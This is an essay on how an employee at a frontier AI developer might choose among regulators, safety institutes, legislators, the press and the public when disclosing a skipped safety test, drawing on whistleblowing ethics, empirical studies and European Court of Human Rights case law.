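# Choosing between regulators, legislators, the press and the public when disclosing AI risks

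## The choice of whom to tell, and why the missing licensing authority matters

External disclosure means telling someone outside a company about a risk or wrongdoing known from inside it. Employees of companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI systems, sometimes learn of dangers that their employers will not act on. An employee who decides to disclose such a danger must then choose whom to tell. This choice is usually harder in AI than in an industry with a strong safety regulator, because several bodies might take an interest in the warning and none of them can do everything needed in response.

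Suppose an engineer at an American AI developer learns that her company has skipped a safety test on a model due out next month, despite publicly promising to run the test before releasing any new model. She has raised the matter with her manager and then with more senior people, without result. She has a copy of the project schedule with the test crossed out. She could now write to a government safety institute, call a legislator's staff, talk to a reporter, or post what she knows on social media. These audiences differ greatly in what they could do with the information before the release.

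Someone in her position can disclose to several kinds of recipient. A regulator enforces rules against companies and can penalise those that break them. A safety institute is a government body that tests and studies advanced AI, usually with the developers' consent and without power to compel them. An outside evaluator is a private organisation, such as METR, that a developer lets examine its models or records. Legislators write laws and hold hearings, journalists publish, and the public is anyone who reads the engineer's post. Philosophers tend to use broader categories. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2022) lists three routes: inside the organisation, to supervisory authorities, and to the public through the media. It treats the public route as the most ethically difficult, and its classification assumes that a supervisory authority exists.

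Most of the writing on this choice is about whistleblowing. Definitions vary, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics*, they usually involve an insider who bypasses the normal chain of command to disclose non-public information about illegal or immoral activity, intending to solve the problem. The engineer fits, since breaking a public promise about safety is arguably immoral even if no law forbids it. External disclosure is slightly broader, because it also covers an employee who thinks her company has behaved honestly but built something dangerous.

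### De George's five conditions

The best-known test of whether an employee may go outside, or must, comes from the business ethicist Richard De George, who had engineers and unsafe products in mind. His conditions, in order, are these:

1. The product will do serious and considerable harm.
2. The employee has told her superiors about her concern.
3. Her immediate superiors have not satisfied her, and she has then used up the channels inside the company, including the board of directors.
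4. She holds documents that would persuade a fair-minded outsider that she is right and the company's policy is wrong.
5. There is strong evidence that going public will prevent the harm.

*DeGeorge's Conditions* (Lee, 2006) reproduces a wording in which an employee who meets the first three conditions is morally permitted to go public. De George also requires the last two, convincing evidence and a good prospect of success, before going public becomes an obligation. The obligation requires more because speaking out can harm the employee. Colleagues often treat whistleblowers badly, and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, people do not generally owe others huge personal sacrifices, least of all ones that are unlikely to achieve anything. One odd result is that an employee with no documents may still be permitted to go public, so long as the harm is real and she has tried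 every internal option.

The engineer's case does not clearly meet these conditions. She has told her superiors but has not gone to the board, and with a month left she may not have time to. TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?*, a page from an engineering ethics course, is more forgiving on this point, requiring her to use only as many internal procedures as are reasonable given the danger to others and her own safety. The requirement of serious harm is harder to meet. De George wrote about products that will hurt people, whereas the engineer knows only that nobody has checked whether the model will, and her documents prove only that the test was skipped. Read strictly, the conditions give her no permission to disclose. It seems more sensible to count a serious, unexamined risk as the relevant harm, and a good deal of disclosure about AI would need that reading, since the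 dangers mostly lie ahead.

The condition about success also varies in strength. Lee's quotation requires "strong evidence" that publicity "will in fact prevent" the harm. TU Delft requires "good reason to believe" that it probably will, at reasonable cost. *Exercise Resources (Hughes Obligatory)*, a teaching page built around a case at Hughes Aircraft, requires only "a reasonable chance of success". Hardly anyone could meet the strictest wording in advance, because they would need strong evidence of how other people will react to news they have not yet heard. An engineer who put her chances at one in three would have no duty under Lee's wording or TU Delft's, but might well have one under the loosest. The loosest version is the usable one, and it can be called the likely-effectiveness condition: a disclosure should have a reasonable chance of bringing about the change it aims at.

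The philosopher Michael Davis gives success less weight and bases the duty to speak on complicity. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his view, an employee must speak when she believes that her firm is engaged in serious wrongdoing and that her own work will contribute to it unless she reveals what she knows. The chance of stopping the release would then not determine whether the engineer has a duty to speak. It would still affect whom she should tell, since even someone who speaks mainly to avoid complicity would presumably prefer that it did some good.

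The likely-effectiveness condition matters most in choosing a recipient, because the engineer's chance of success depends on whom she tells. How bad the harm would be, what she has tried inside the company and what her documents prove are the same whether she writes to an institute or calls a reporter. De George treated going public as a single act with a single set of prospects, so his conditions don't address whom to tell. Applying them here means judging the chance of success separately for each recipient.

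### What a licensing authority settles

A licensing authority is a body that can grant or withdraw the permission a company needs to build or sell a product. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration certifies an airliner's design before airlines may carry passengers in it, and can ground aircraft already in service. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors and can order an operator to shut one down. For an engineer at a company regulated by either agency, it is fairly clear whom to tell if her employer skips a required test, because the agency can check her claim against the company's records and stop the product if the claim is true.

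Licensing also changes what an insider has to prove. A company that needs permission has to show that its product is safe enough, and a missing test weakens its case. The engineer therefore only has to show that the test was not run, and her schedule is enough evidence of that. Without a licensing requirement, anyone who wants to stop the release has to show that the model is dangerous, and the best evidence would have come from the test the company skipped.

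### The position in December 2026

No federal statute in the United States requires a developer to get permission before releasing a frontier model. President Trump signed an order creating a 30-day window for developers to give national security agencies early access to their most cyber-capable systems, but Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) describes the scheme as voluntary, with no authority for the government to approve or block a launch. Officials do seem able to act after a model is released. Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026), a partisan article whose details deserve some caution, reports that on June 12 a Commerce Department directive cut off foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that Anthropic shut everyone out because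 it couldn't check its users' citizenship. Firmer powers remain proposals. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's survey, includes the FRONTIER Act, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", and the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. Democrats take over both houses of Congress in January, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) still described the shape of their AI legislation as unclear on December 1. Engineers outside the United States, such as those in Brussels or Beijing, would face different rules and offices.

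Some observers think the United States already has de facto licensing. In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration had begun dictating which companies could use the newest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026, republished by ChinaTechNews). A White House official replied that the administration does not approve private companies' releases. By October, the administration had an unpublished framework for frontier models. The open questions listed in Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) include which models the framework covers and who has access to it.

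Even if Conner's label is right, the engineer is not much better off, because she cannot look up whether the framework covers her company's model, whether it requires the test that her company skipped, or which official would want to know. An informal system like this one may still constrain a developer, but an insider needs a published rule to point to and an office that will take her report.

The bills would not quite create a licensing authority either. The FRONTIER Act comes closest to helping the engineer, because the Secretary's order could reach a model still in development. But the Secretary would first have to find an imminent catastrophic risk, and a test struck from the schedule does not show one. The bill would also require ongoing safety assessments and independent audits, which might make skipping the test a breach in its own right, but that would not by itself hold back the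 product until the test is done. Some campaign platforms do propose a true licensing authority. Abdul El-Sayed, the senator-elect from Michigan, has called for an independent agency that could inspect developers and block releases. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, expects Democrats to push for a department that approves models. In remarks quoted by Freedom Bunker, he predicts that its officials would use approvals to suppress dissenting opinion. Whatever the merits of such a body, the engineer has a month and has to choose among the recipients that exist.

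### Understanding, power and duty

A licensing authority combines three things that an insider would otherwise have to look for in different places. Its staff can understand the warning because they know what the test was for and what skipping it means. It has the power to act because the product cannot go on sale without its consent. It also has a duty to act, because examining such claims is its job and someone can hold it to account for ignoring one.

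Without a licensing authority, no single recipient clearly has the expertise to understand the engineer's warning, the power to act on it and the duty to answer it. A safety institute probably understands the warning better than anyone else on her list, and its staff may have tested earlier models from the same company. But it cannot order the company to wait, and if its access depends on developers' consent, it has some reason to stay on good terms with them. A legislator belongs to a body with great power, but that body works mostly through statutes and hearings, which take longer than a month. The legislator's staff may never have read a safety evaluation, and nothing obliges them to take up one caller's complaint. A reporter can publish within days, which may or may not embarrass the company into running the test. Readers of the engineer's own post have no means to check it and no responsibility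 for what happens next. If the account of the June directive is right, the executive branch has the power to take a model away from its users, and the agencies with early access may also have the expertise. But as far as outsiders can tell, it has no settled duty to receive a warning like hers and answer it.

The separation does more harm than it might appear to, because a disclosure that relies on a single recipient needs that recipient to have all three. The chance that it delays the release is roughly the product of three probabilities, namely that the recipient understands the warning, that a recipient who understands it has the means to impose a delay, and that one with the means uses them. If these are 0.9, 1 and 0.8 for a licensing authority, the chance of a delay is 0.72. If they are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5 for a safety institute, it is 0.045. These figures are made up, but it is difficult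 to find plausible ones that make a delay likely when the recipient is very weak on any of the three, however strong it is on the other two.

Duty is the easiest of the three to overlook, but without it a body able to act on a serious warning may not do so. Jeff Morris worked for the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, whose financial planners were giving elderly and vulnerable customers advice that lost them a great deal of money. He took the matter to the bank and to ASIC, the Australian regulator that licenses financial services firms. According to Novakovic (2023), in *Corporate whistleblowing*, he spent five years trying to get them to put things right, and also tried to force a parliamentary inquiry, before he went to the media in 2013. The bank then fired planners who had been involved, and a royal commission into the industry followed. The case shows that the power to grant and withdraw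 licences is not enough if nobody makes the regulator use it, though one case cannot show how often regulators fail to act on warnings. Morris could also take longer than the engineer can, because he wanted to end a practice that went on year after year and she wants to affect a release next month.

Lawmakers can require an agency to receive reports about AI risks without giving it the power to license AI systems. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, from the legal research group LawAI, recommends that any federal bill on AI whistleblowers set up a hotline or a designated office for these reports, and notes that existing statutes on railroads and road transport often direct an agency to establish a reporting process. The office would receive and process disclosures and "perhaps" respond to them. If it had to accept the engineer's report but didn't have to respond, and couldn't delay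 the release, she would have a safe place to send the schedule but little assurance that anything would follow.

A recipient who understands a warning may pass it to someone with the power to act on it. The safety institute might call someone at the Commerce Department, or a newspaper story might lead a senator to write to the company. An insider who has no licensing authority to go to is usually relying on something like this. Each step takes time and adds people who know what she disclosed and perhaps who she is. So she has to judge each recipient partly by whom it is likely to tell next, and how soon.

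## Likely effectiveness: what a disclosure can be expected to change

How effective a disclosure is likely to be depends on what it is meant to change. The engineer might want her company to hold the model back until it has run the test, an official investigation into why the test came off the schedule, or a law that makes such tests compulsory. A legislator's staff could be the right people to approach about the law but close to useless for stopping a release that is a month away. Nobody can tell her whether a given recipient is likely to be effective until she has decided which of these changes she wants and how much she cares about each.

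Insiders choose what change to aim for, so they can meet the likely-effectiveness condition by aiming for very little. If the engineer only wants more people to know about the skipped test, a post on social media is almost certain to succeed. The condition is useful only if the change would reduce the danger or right the wrong.

People who study whistleblowing after the event use a stricter definition. *Whistleblowing as a protracted process* (Vandekerckhove and Phillips, 2017) takes its definition from the management scholars Janet Near and Marcia Miceli, who count whistleblowing as effective to the extent that a wrongful practice or omission stops "at least partly because of whistleblowing and within a reasonable time frame". This covers the engineer's case, since she is worried about something the company failed to do. A reasonable time for her is less than a month. But the definition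 can only be applied once the results are known, and she has to choose beforehand, so it is fairer to judge her on what she could have known when she chose. Writing to a well-placed senator would not be a bad choice just because the senator resigned the next morning and the disclosure failed.

She also has to compare each option with staying silent, because some of what she hopes for may happen anyway. Suppose the company already has a 30% chance of postponing the release for commercial reasons, and a news story would raise that to 45%. The story would then add 15 percentage points. If a colleague has already given the same schedule to the same reporter, her own disclosure adds almost nothing, even if the story stops the release.

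### Comparing recipients with numbers

These points fit into a formula. For each recipient, the insider takes every outcome that matters, multiplies the probability that her disclosure adds to it by the value of that outcome, sums the results, and subtracts the harm that telling this recipient would do:

Expected gain = sum over outcomes of (added probability × value) − harm

Telling nobody scores zero, so a recipient with a negative total is a worse choice than silence. The added probability should include whatever happens if the recipient passes the warning on to someone else, and it can be negative. In *Don't blow the whistle!* (2025), Brian Martin draws on his years with the support group Whistleblowers Australia to point out that speaking up alerts the people responsible, who can then destroy evidence and prepare a cover story. If a disclosure did only that, an investigation would be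 less likely to succeed than if nobody had spoken up.

Suppose the engineer cares about three outcomes, and values a delay long enough to run the test at 100, an official investigation at 30, and a later law at 50. These values and all the figures in the table are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

| | Safety institute | Legislator | Press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added probability of a delay (value 100) | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
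| Added probability of an investigation (value 30) | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Added probability of a later law (value 50) | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Harm | 1 | 3 | 12 |
| **Total before the release** | 7.5 | 9.5 | 11 |
| **Total after the release** | 2.5 | 7.5 | −4 |

The probabilities roughly match the strengths and weaknesses described earlier for each recipient. A news story does the most harm because it reaches everyone, including people who could misuse what it reveals, and may hurt colleagues who had no part in the decision.

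Before the release, the press comes out slightly ahead. Its total is 0.15 × 100 + 0.20 × 30 + 0.04 × 50, which makes 23, less 12 for the harm. If the engineer learns about the skipped test only after the model is out, nobody can delay the release any more and the first row drops out. The press then scores minus 4, so telling a reporter would be worse than saying nothing, and the legislator becomes the best choice. (A fuller version would add a row for withdrawing a model already on sale, which the reported June directive suggests is possible.)

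The ranking before the release is sensitive to small errors. If a news story added 0.13 to the chance of a delay instead of 0.15, the press would rank below the legislator, and no engineer can estimate her chances that precisely. The ranking after the release is much more robust. The press would match the legislator only if it added about 0.58 to the chance of an investigation, instead of 0.20. So an insider who is quite unsure of her numbers can still, in some situations, be fairly sure whom to tell.

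The value of 100 for a delay is uncertain because the engineer doesn't know whether the model is dangerous. She might get 100 by assuming a one-in-five chance that the test would reveal a danger worth 600 to avoid, and a four-in-five chance that the delay would do people 25 worth of harm with no benefit (0.2 × 600 − 0.8 × 25 = 100). If she put the chance of danger at one in twenty, the value would fall to about 6. With the other numbers unchanged, the press would then score about minus 3 even before the release, and the legislator about 7.6. Her estimate of the danger can therefore matter as much to her choice of recipient as anything she knows about reporters or senators.

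### What studies of other industries found

An insider needs some idea of how likely a disclosure is to change anything, but research on whistleblowing offers less help than one might expect. In *Effective Whistle-Blowing*, Near and Miceli (1995) described empirical work on what makes whistleblowers effective as "woefully absent", and thought it inappropriate to encourage whistleblowing without knowing something about what makes it work. Their theory, as Vandekerckhove and Phillips summarise it, is that a powerful recipient makes whistleblowing more effective, but only if that recipient supports the whistleblower. This is close to the earlier point that a recipient's power does little good without a duty, or at least a willingness, to use it.

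Much of the research since then has compared employees who complained inside their organisation with employees who went outside it. Dworkin and Baucus (1998) examined 33 legal cases of employees fired for whistleblowing. According to Vandekerckhove and Phillips, the employees who went outside were more likely to set off investigations and remedial action. Those who stayed inside usually failed to stop the wrongdoing, partly because most of them complained to managers who were involved in it. However, the employees who went outside also tended to have better evidence, which would have helped them with any audience. Miceli and Near (2002) found no significant difference between the two groups in three field studies of US federal employees and North American auditors.

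Even a clear result on internal versus outside reporting would not help the engineer much, because she has already reported internally and everyone on her list is outside. Vandekerckhove and Phillips separate the outside recipients. They coded the notes that advisers at a British advice line, Public Concern at Work, had made on 868 callers who had raised a concern at least once. They counted a result as positive if the caller either said the wrongdoing had stopped or had high expectations of an investigation. Among first attempts with a known result, 11% of 349 reports to line managers had a positive result, compared with 53% of 19 reports to regulators and 64% of 14 reports to other outside bodies, a group that included the police, members of Parliament and campaigning organisations. On second attempts, the figures were 59% for regulators and 53% for other outside bodies, with 32 cases each.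 Only four reports to the media had a known result.

The difference in effectiveness between line managers and outside bodies is large enough to take seriously. Vandekerckhove and Phillips also conclude that regulators are more effective than other outside bodies, but that difference is not large enough to take seriously. Their best evidence is that regulators did better on later attempts while the other bodies did worse, but by the third attempt they had only 18 cases for one group and 11 for the other.

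Most of the positive results were also investigations that callers trusted. Going by the published percentages, callers described 69 reports to regulators over their first three attempts, and the wrongdoing had stopped after two of them. It had stopped after five of the 57 reports to other outside bodies. Some of the investigations may have succeeded after the caller last rang the advice line. Even so, the study mostly covers the outcome that the engineer values at 30 and contains very little evidence about the one she values at 100. The wrongdoing was recurrent in 86% of cases, so an investigation that took six months could still do some good. British whistleblowing law names these regulators as proper recipients of disclosures, and the engineer has no equivalent for frontier AI.

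The best-known American study, *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010), examines who exposed frauds reported at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Dyck and colleagues took shareholder lawsuits against companies with at least $750 million in assets and discarded the weaker suits, which left 216 alleged frauds. They read about 800 news articles on each one to identify who had set off the exposure. Leaving aside frauds that came out through the companies' own governance, employees exposed 17%, the media 13%, industry regulators 13%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices securities fraud, 7%. When the cases were weighted by the size of the fines and settlements, the media's share rose to 24%.

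These figures make the press look important in big cases, but they record who started each exposure, and an employee who tips off a reporter contributes to it as well as the reporter. Dyck and colleagues credited the media only when a story attributed its information to nobody, and they admit that an employee may have secretly tipped off the party they credited. They also traced the start of each scandal further back than most people would. For Enron, they credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee whom the press called the Enron whistleblower.

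The study does provide evidence about the harm that the formula subtracts. Among employees named in the news reports, 82% alleged that they had lost their jobs, quit under duress or had their responsibilities significantly altered as a result of their disclosures. The harm includes the engineer's own losses as well as other people's, and hers will usually be larger if the recipient is likely to make her name public.

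### Official bodies that disappoint

The most negative findings about official recipients come from Australia. *Behold the Shut-Eyed Sentry* (De Maria and Jan, 1996) reports interviews with 49 Queensland whistleblowers about 299 alleged acts of wrongdoing, which had drawn 146 responses from agencies. The whistleblowers rated few of those responses as effective. According to Martin, fewer than one approach in ten was helpful and some did harm. De Maria and Jan blame the poor results partly on standards of evidence they consider impossibly high, and partly on weak funding and narrow terms of reference.

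Their study recorded how whistleblowers felt about the agencies. It did not test whether the complaints were sound, so an agency that investigated properly and correctly found nothing would probably have been counted as a failure. The engineer should still take seriously the criticism that agencies have narrow terms of reference. An office that deals with breaches of law may be unable to act on a broken public promise, however good her documents are.

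Martin also writes that outside agencies often refer a complaint back to the organisation it concerns, because they lack the staff or detailed knowledge to investigate it themselves. An employee who wanted an independent investigation then ends up with one run by her employer. A safety institute that received the engineer's schedule might likewise have to ask the company what had happened.

Martin writes in *Don't blow the whistle!* that publicity, in the media or throughout the organisation, was the crucial factor in nearly every case he knows of in which a disclosure changed something. His main example is Richard Boyle, who worked for the Australian Tax Office and objected to debt-recovery practices that were crippling small businesses. Boyle complained internally, then to the tax ombudsman, and then went to the media. The tax office stopped the practices after the coverage. It also fired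 Boyle, and prosecutors charged him with offences related to how he had gathered his information.

Boyle's case suggests that the press can succeed where an ombudsman has not. Going to the press first might not have worked as well, since a reporter may find a story more attractive once an official body has ignored it. Elsewhere Martin discusses a testing centre at the University of New South Wales, where the main push for reform seems to have come from media reports that followed official investigations. When recipients act one after another like this, it is hard to tell how much each contributed, and the formula requires an estimate of what telling one recipient adds.

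### Missing failures and hard cases

Samples of disclosures are almost never representative, and they are biased in different directions. Dyck and colleagues could study only frauds that became public, and they acknowledge that their data omit frauds that were never caught or were stopped before the public heard of them. Such data also omit calls that reporters didn't return and employees who kept quiet, of whom there may be many. In health care, where US law often gives people who report fraud against the government a share of the money recovered, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, against 14% in other industries. If the reward explains most of that difference, many employees elsewhere presumably knew something and said nothing.

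The British and Australian samples probably over-represent failed disclosures. Vandekerckhove and Phillips point out that people whose concern led to a prompt correction have little reason to ring an advice line, and Martin concedes that the people who approach Whistleblowers Australia are not a fair sample either. The Queensland study may have a deeper problem. In *Whistleblowers and Organizational Protesters*, De Maria defines a whistleblower as someone who suffers for the disclosure, and cites his work with Jan for the definition. If the researchers chose their 49 interviewees on that basis, they excluded anyone who had not suffered for their disclosure.

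Quiet successes are particularly easy to miss. Boise State University's *The Whistleblowing Paradox* (2026) cites Stubben and Welch (2020), who found that organisations with active internal reporting systems have fewer government fines and lawsuits. One explanation is that these organisations fix problems before outsiders hear of them, though well-run companies may have both better reporting systems and fewer problems. If an official rings a company and gets a test reinstated, researchers would also have nothing to count, which would make institutes and regulators look less useful than they are.

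A study that counts only successes can badly mislead an insider about her chances. Suppose that 1,000 insiders take concerns to reporters and 13 of them expose a fraud, while 20 take concerns to a regulator and 7 of them do. A study of exposed frauds would credit the press with almost twice as many as the regulator, even though the chance of success was 1.3% with the press and 35% with the regulator. Dyck and colleagues report the share of exposures that began with each party, but an insider needs to know how often attempts through each party succeed, which nobody can work out without knowing how many people tried.

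Success rates are also a poor guide to which recipient is more effective, because recipients get different cases. In the British sample, about 90% of first attempts stayed inside the organisation, and the share that went outside rose to 36% by the third attempt. The press often hears about a problem only after several other people have failed to deal with it. Suppose a regulator resolves 60 out of 100 cases and the remaining 40 go to newspapers, which resolve 10. The regulator's success rate is 60% and the newspapers' is 25%, but the regulator had already failed to resolve all 40 of the newspapers' cases, so the press was the better choice for someone with one of them.

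Reporters also choose what to cover, which has the opposite effect. If they pick large, well-documented scandals, their record will overstate an ordinary insider's chances of success with the press. Nobody knows how far the two effects cancel out. The studies give the engineer reasonable grounds to expect more from a body that can investigate than from a fourth talk with her managers, and to think that publicity can get an organisation to change when officials have failed. Beyond that, she will learn more from the facts of her own case. Later sections cover research on individual recipients, such as studies of legislative hearings and news coverage.

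### Can an insider predict success?

Insiders seem to be poor at predicting what will happen when they speak up. Rothschild and Miethe (1999) interviewed more than 200 American whistleblowers, who, according to Vandekerckhove and Phillips, had almost never foreseen the consequences correctly. Many had raised a problem with a manager, expecting the manager to fix it. If this is typical, the likely-effectiveness condition depends on a forecast that insiders are bad at making. Employees who would rather stay quiet can also use the condition as an excuse, since they can usually find reasons to think nobody will listen.

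One response is to do without the condition. *A justification of whistleblowing* (2017) holds that a disclosure on a matter of public interest is justified if the person making it has the proper intent and communicates in the right way, which includes being informative and truthful. The engineer can check those things about herself tonight. But she could write the same honest and informative letter to all three recipients, so the account would not tell her which of them to send it to. (Whether a disclosure with no chance of success can be justified at all is a separate question, and a later section deals with it.)

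It would be better to keep the condition but require a less demanding forecast. Many of the people Rothschild and Miethe interviewed did not know they were whistleblowing when they first spoke up, so they had probably made no forecast. An engineer choosing between outside recipients is better placed to make one, because she can find out whether the legislature sits before the release date, whether the institute has an agreement with her employer, and whether a reporter has handled technical documents well. Few people appear to check such things early. Only 5% of callers in the British sample rang the advice line before raising their concern with anyone.

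Her chances also depend partly on what she does. Martin thinks whistleblowers would gain more from practical skills than from better laws. The skills he lists include collecting documents, writing a short and unemotional account, and understanding what journalists need. The engineer's schedule means little to someone who has never seen one. If the engineer adds the company's public promise to run the test and a page explaining what the test was for, a busy legislative aide could act on it the same day. Someone who estimates a 5% chance of success could perhaps raise it considerably with a weekend's work, and she should do that work before deciding that the condition rules her out.

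Uncertainty about whether a disclosure will work is a bigger problem for deciding whether an insider must disclose than for deciding whom to tell. Under De George's conditions, an engineer who cannot tell whether anyone will act has no obligation to speak, which seems wrong when the stakes are high. A fixed threshold such as "probably" would require her to speak about a minor fault she had a 60% chance of fixing, but not about a catastrophe she had a 10% chance of preventing. Considering both the chance of success and the size of the harm, as the formula does, avoids this problem but doesn't settle how much the insider must sacrifice.

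The formula also has a weakness when the stakes are very high. If the engineer values a delay at 10,000 instead of 100, the totals come to about 500 for the institute, 200 for the legislator and 1,500 for the press. A harm of 12 then makes no difference to the choice, and by the formula she should go to whoever has the best chance of stopping the release. Someone who already wants to talk to a reporter can get this answer by imagining a worse disaster. Some dangers would justify a number that large, but for some of those the harm from publicity would also be greater, for example if the story showed attackers where the model was weak. An engineer who is tempted to use 10,000 should be able to explain what she thinks the missing test would have found, and why.

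## Proportionality: telling no more people than the aim needs

In the comparison of recipients, the harm from each disclosure was fixed, at 1 for the safety institute and 12 for the press, but the engineer can change those figures. If she removes her colleagues' names from the schedule before giving it to a reporter, the story does less harm and is about as likely to delay the release. Proportionality requires a disclosure to be suited to its aim, no wider than the aim needs, and worth the harm it does. Lawyers call these three requirements suitability, necessity and balance.

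Suitability is the easiest condition to satisfy, because the disclosure only has to be capable of helping. If the engineer wants to delay the release, a letter to a legislator is unsuitable when the legislator's chamber is in recess until after the release. Likely effectiveness is stricter, since it requires a reasonable chance of success.

A disclosure fails the necessity test if another option would serve the aim at least as well and do less harm. The balance test compares the disclosure's harm with its expected good, which is roughly what the formula for expected gain already does.

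A disclosure can pass the test of balance and still fail the test of necessity. Suppose that removing the names from a news story cuts its harm from 12 to 8, so that the engineer's total for the press rises from 11 to 15. The version with the names still does more good than harm, but the names are unnecessary because the story does as much good without them. A disclosure can also be necessary for an aim that is too small to justify it. If the only way to get a misleading sentence off the company's website were to publish the model's known weaknesses, the engineer should not publish them.

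### The size of the audience and the amount disclosed

A disclosure can go further than it needs to by reaching too many people or by revealing too much. The engineer can limit the audience and the amount of detail separately. For example, she can tell the public that her company skipped a test and give the details of the test only to an expert body.

| What she could disclose | Who needs it if she wants a delay | Main harm if everyone has it |
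|---|---|---|
| The company skipped a test it had publicly promised to run | The public, whose reaction may put pressure on the company | Damage to the company's reputation |
| The schedule, without names | A reporter or official who has to confirm her claim | Competitors learn some of the company's plans |
| What the test looks for and how it works | Experts who have to judge how much the omission matters | Attackers learn where to probe the model |
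| Colleagues' names and messages | Usually nobody at this stage | People who had no part in the decision suffer for it |

In *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing*, the philosopher Candice Delmas (2015) argues that insiders have a duty to limit harm, and compares two people who leaked American government secrets. Edward Snowden could have published his documents on the National Security Agency's surveillance himself, but he gave them to journalists, who edited them before publication, so the public learned about the programme without seeing everything he had taken. Chelsea Manning gave more than 750,000 documents to WikiLeaks, which put them online unedited. Delmas thinks this lack of care counts against the justification for Manning's leak but doesn't necessarily undermine it, given how much the documents added to public debate.

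If the engineer holds back the details, the company can easily deny that it skipped a test, and readers can't tell whether the denial is true. She can reduce this problem by letting a reporter read the schedule if the paper agrees not to print it. Even a short summary can reveal more than she intends. If the reporter writes that the missing test concerned cyberattacks, attackers learn what nobody has checked, so "a safety test" may be a better description for the public.

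### How the European Court of Human Rights weighs disclosures

The European Court of Human Rights has spent almost two decades deciding how far the right to free expression protects insiders who disclose confidential information. It asks whether the punishment was proportionate, which is slightly different from asking whether the disclosure was proportionate. Its judgments also don't protect an engineer at an American company, but they are useful to her because the judges weighed real disclosures, including the choice of recipient.

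The Moldovan Prosecutor General's Office dismissed an employee who had given a newspaper letters suggesting that the deputy speaker of parliament had put pressure on prosecutors over a case against police officers. In *Guja v. Moldova* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights held that an insider should normally go first to a superior or another competent body, and to the public only as a last resort, when the narrower route is "clearly impracticable". Moldova, however, had no procedure for reporting such concerns, and the Prosecutor General had known about the deputy speaker's letter for about six months and had shown no intention of responding. The government suggested that the employee could have gone to parliament or the ombudsman, but gave no satisfactory evidence that either would have worked. The court concluded that going to a newspaper could be justified.

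In *Heinisch v. Germany* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights treated it as a point in favour of Brigitte Heinisch's good faith that she had not gone straight to the media or handed out leaflets to get as much attention as possible. Heinisch was a geriatric nurse at a company majority-owned by the state of Berlin. According to the note on the case, she and her colleagues regularly told management between January 2003 and October 2004 that they were short of staff, and an inspection found serious shortcomings in care. She then filed a criminal complaint against her employer, which dismissed her. The court found a violation of her freedom of expression.

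The court's Grand Chamber, which hears its most important cases, revised the approach in the European Court of Human Rights' *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023). Raphaël Halet worked for the accountancy firm PwC and gave a journalist 14 tax returns of multinational companies, along with two covering letters. A Luxembourg court fined him €1,000. The Grand Chamber ruled in his favour, using six criteria that go back to Guja's case. The court's own summary of its case law, the European Court of Human Rights' *Article 10 Whistle-blowing* (2026), gives them in this order:

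1. The channels the insider used, and whether others were available.
2. The authenticity of the information, including how carefully the insider checked it.
3. The insider's good faith.
4. The public interest in the information.
5. The detriment that the disclosure caused.
6. The severity of the punishment.

The court does not rank these criteria but considers them all together. The severity of the punishment doesn't help an insider choose a recipient, since it depends on what others do to her afterwards. The criterion on channels is close to necessity, and the court weighs the public interest against the detriment much as the balance part requires.

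The Grand Chamber kept the general preference for reporting internally but allowed an insider to go outside directly if the internal channel is unreliable, if she is likely to face retaliation, or if the information concerns the essence of the employer's activity. The last exception applied to Halet. The tax arrangements were legal and part of PwC's normal business, so his superiors had no wrongdoing to stop. The court accepted that in such a case an insider may go directly to an external channel, including the media where necessary.

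The engineer's case is only partly like Halet's. If the company's leaders decided to skip the test to release earlier, another internal complaint is unlikely to succeed. But breaking a safety promise is hardly the company's normal business, and a board might want to know about it. Keeping the outside disclosure narrow would not excuse failing to raise the matter internally. In *Bathellier v. France* (2010), an employee of an energy company wrote to the prefect, a government official, about the state of the electricity network. The court rejected his case as inadmissible, and *Halet* cites it as an example of an insider who knew about the internal channels and gave no convincing reason for not using them. The engineer has at least told her manager and more senior people.

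In *Halet*, the court held that the public interest in an insider's disclosure can cover lawful but reprehensible conduct, and private companies as well as public bodies. That interest carries the most weight when the conduct is unlawful, less when it is reprehensible, and least when the matter starts a controversy about whether the public interest is harmed. A broken promise to test a model for safety would probably count as reprehensible. An employee who thinks her company has behaved honestly but built something dangerous would have a weaker case. Her disclosure might not even fit the last category, which the court described as information about how public authorities function.

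The Luxembourg court had discounted Halet's documents because another PwC employee had already exposed the firm's tax work, and the court required information that was "essential, new and previously unknown". The Grand Chamber rejected this reasoning, pointing out that people sometimes have to raise the alarm several times before the authorities deal with a complaint. An engineer's disclosure may still deserve protection after a colleague has spoken to the press, if her documents make the problem easier to understand.

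Halet had asked the court to drop the criterion of harm to the employer, but the court widened it to cover all the harm that a disclosure does. In his case that included harm to PwC's clients, the breach of professional secrecy and the theft of the data. The court decided that the public interest outweighed all of it. The wider criterion suits AI better, because the worst harm from a careless disclosure may fall on an attacker's targets who have never dealt with the company.

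### State secrets and company secrets

Much of the philosophical work on unauthorised disclosure concerns government secrets. Delmas considers insiders who take and publish classified information in a democracy, and her argument that they do something presumptively wrong has four steps:

1. In a legitimate democracy, citizens decide collectively how to allocate state power, including the power to decide what stays secret.
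2. They therefore have a moral duty to respect that allocation.
3. An insider who leaks classified information crosses the boundary around state secrets in order to challenge how the state allocates or uses power.
4. The leak is therefore wrong unless something outweighs the duty.

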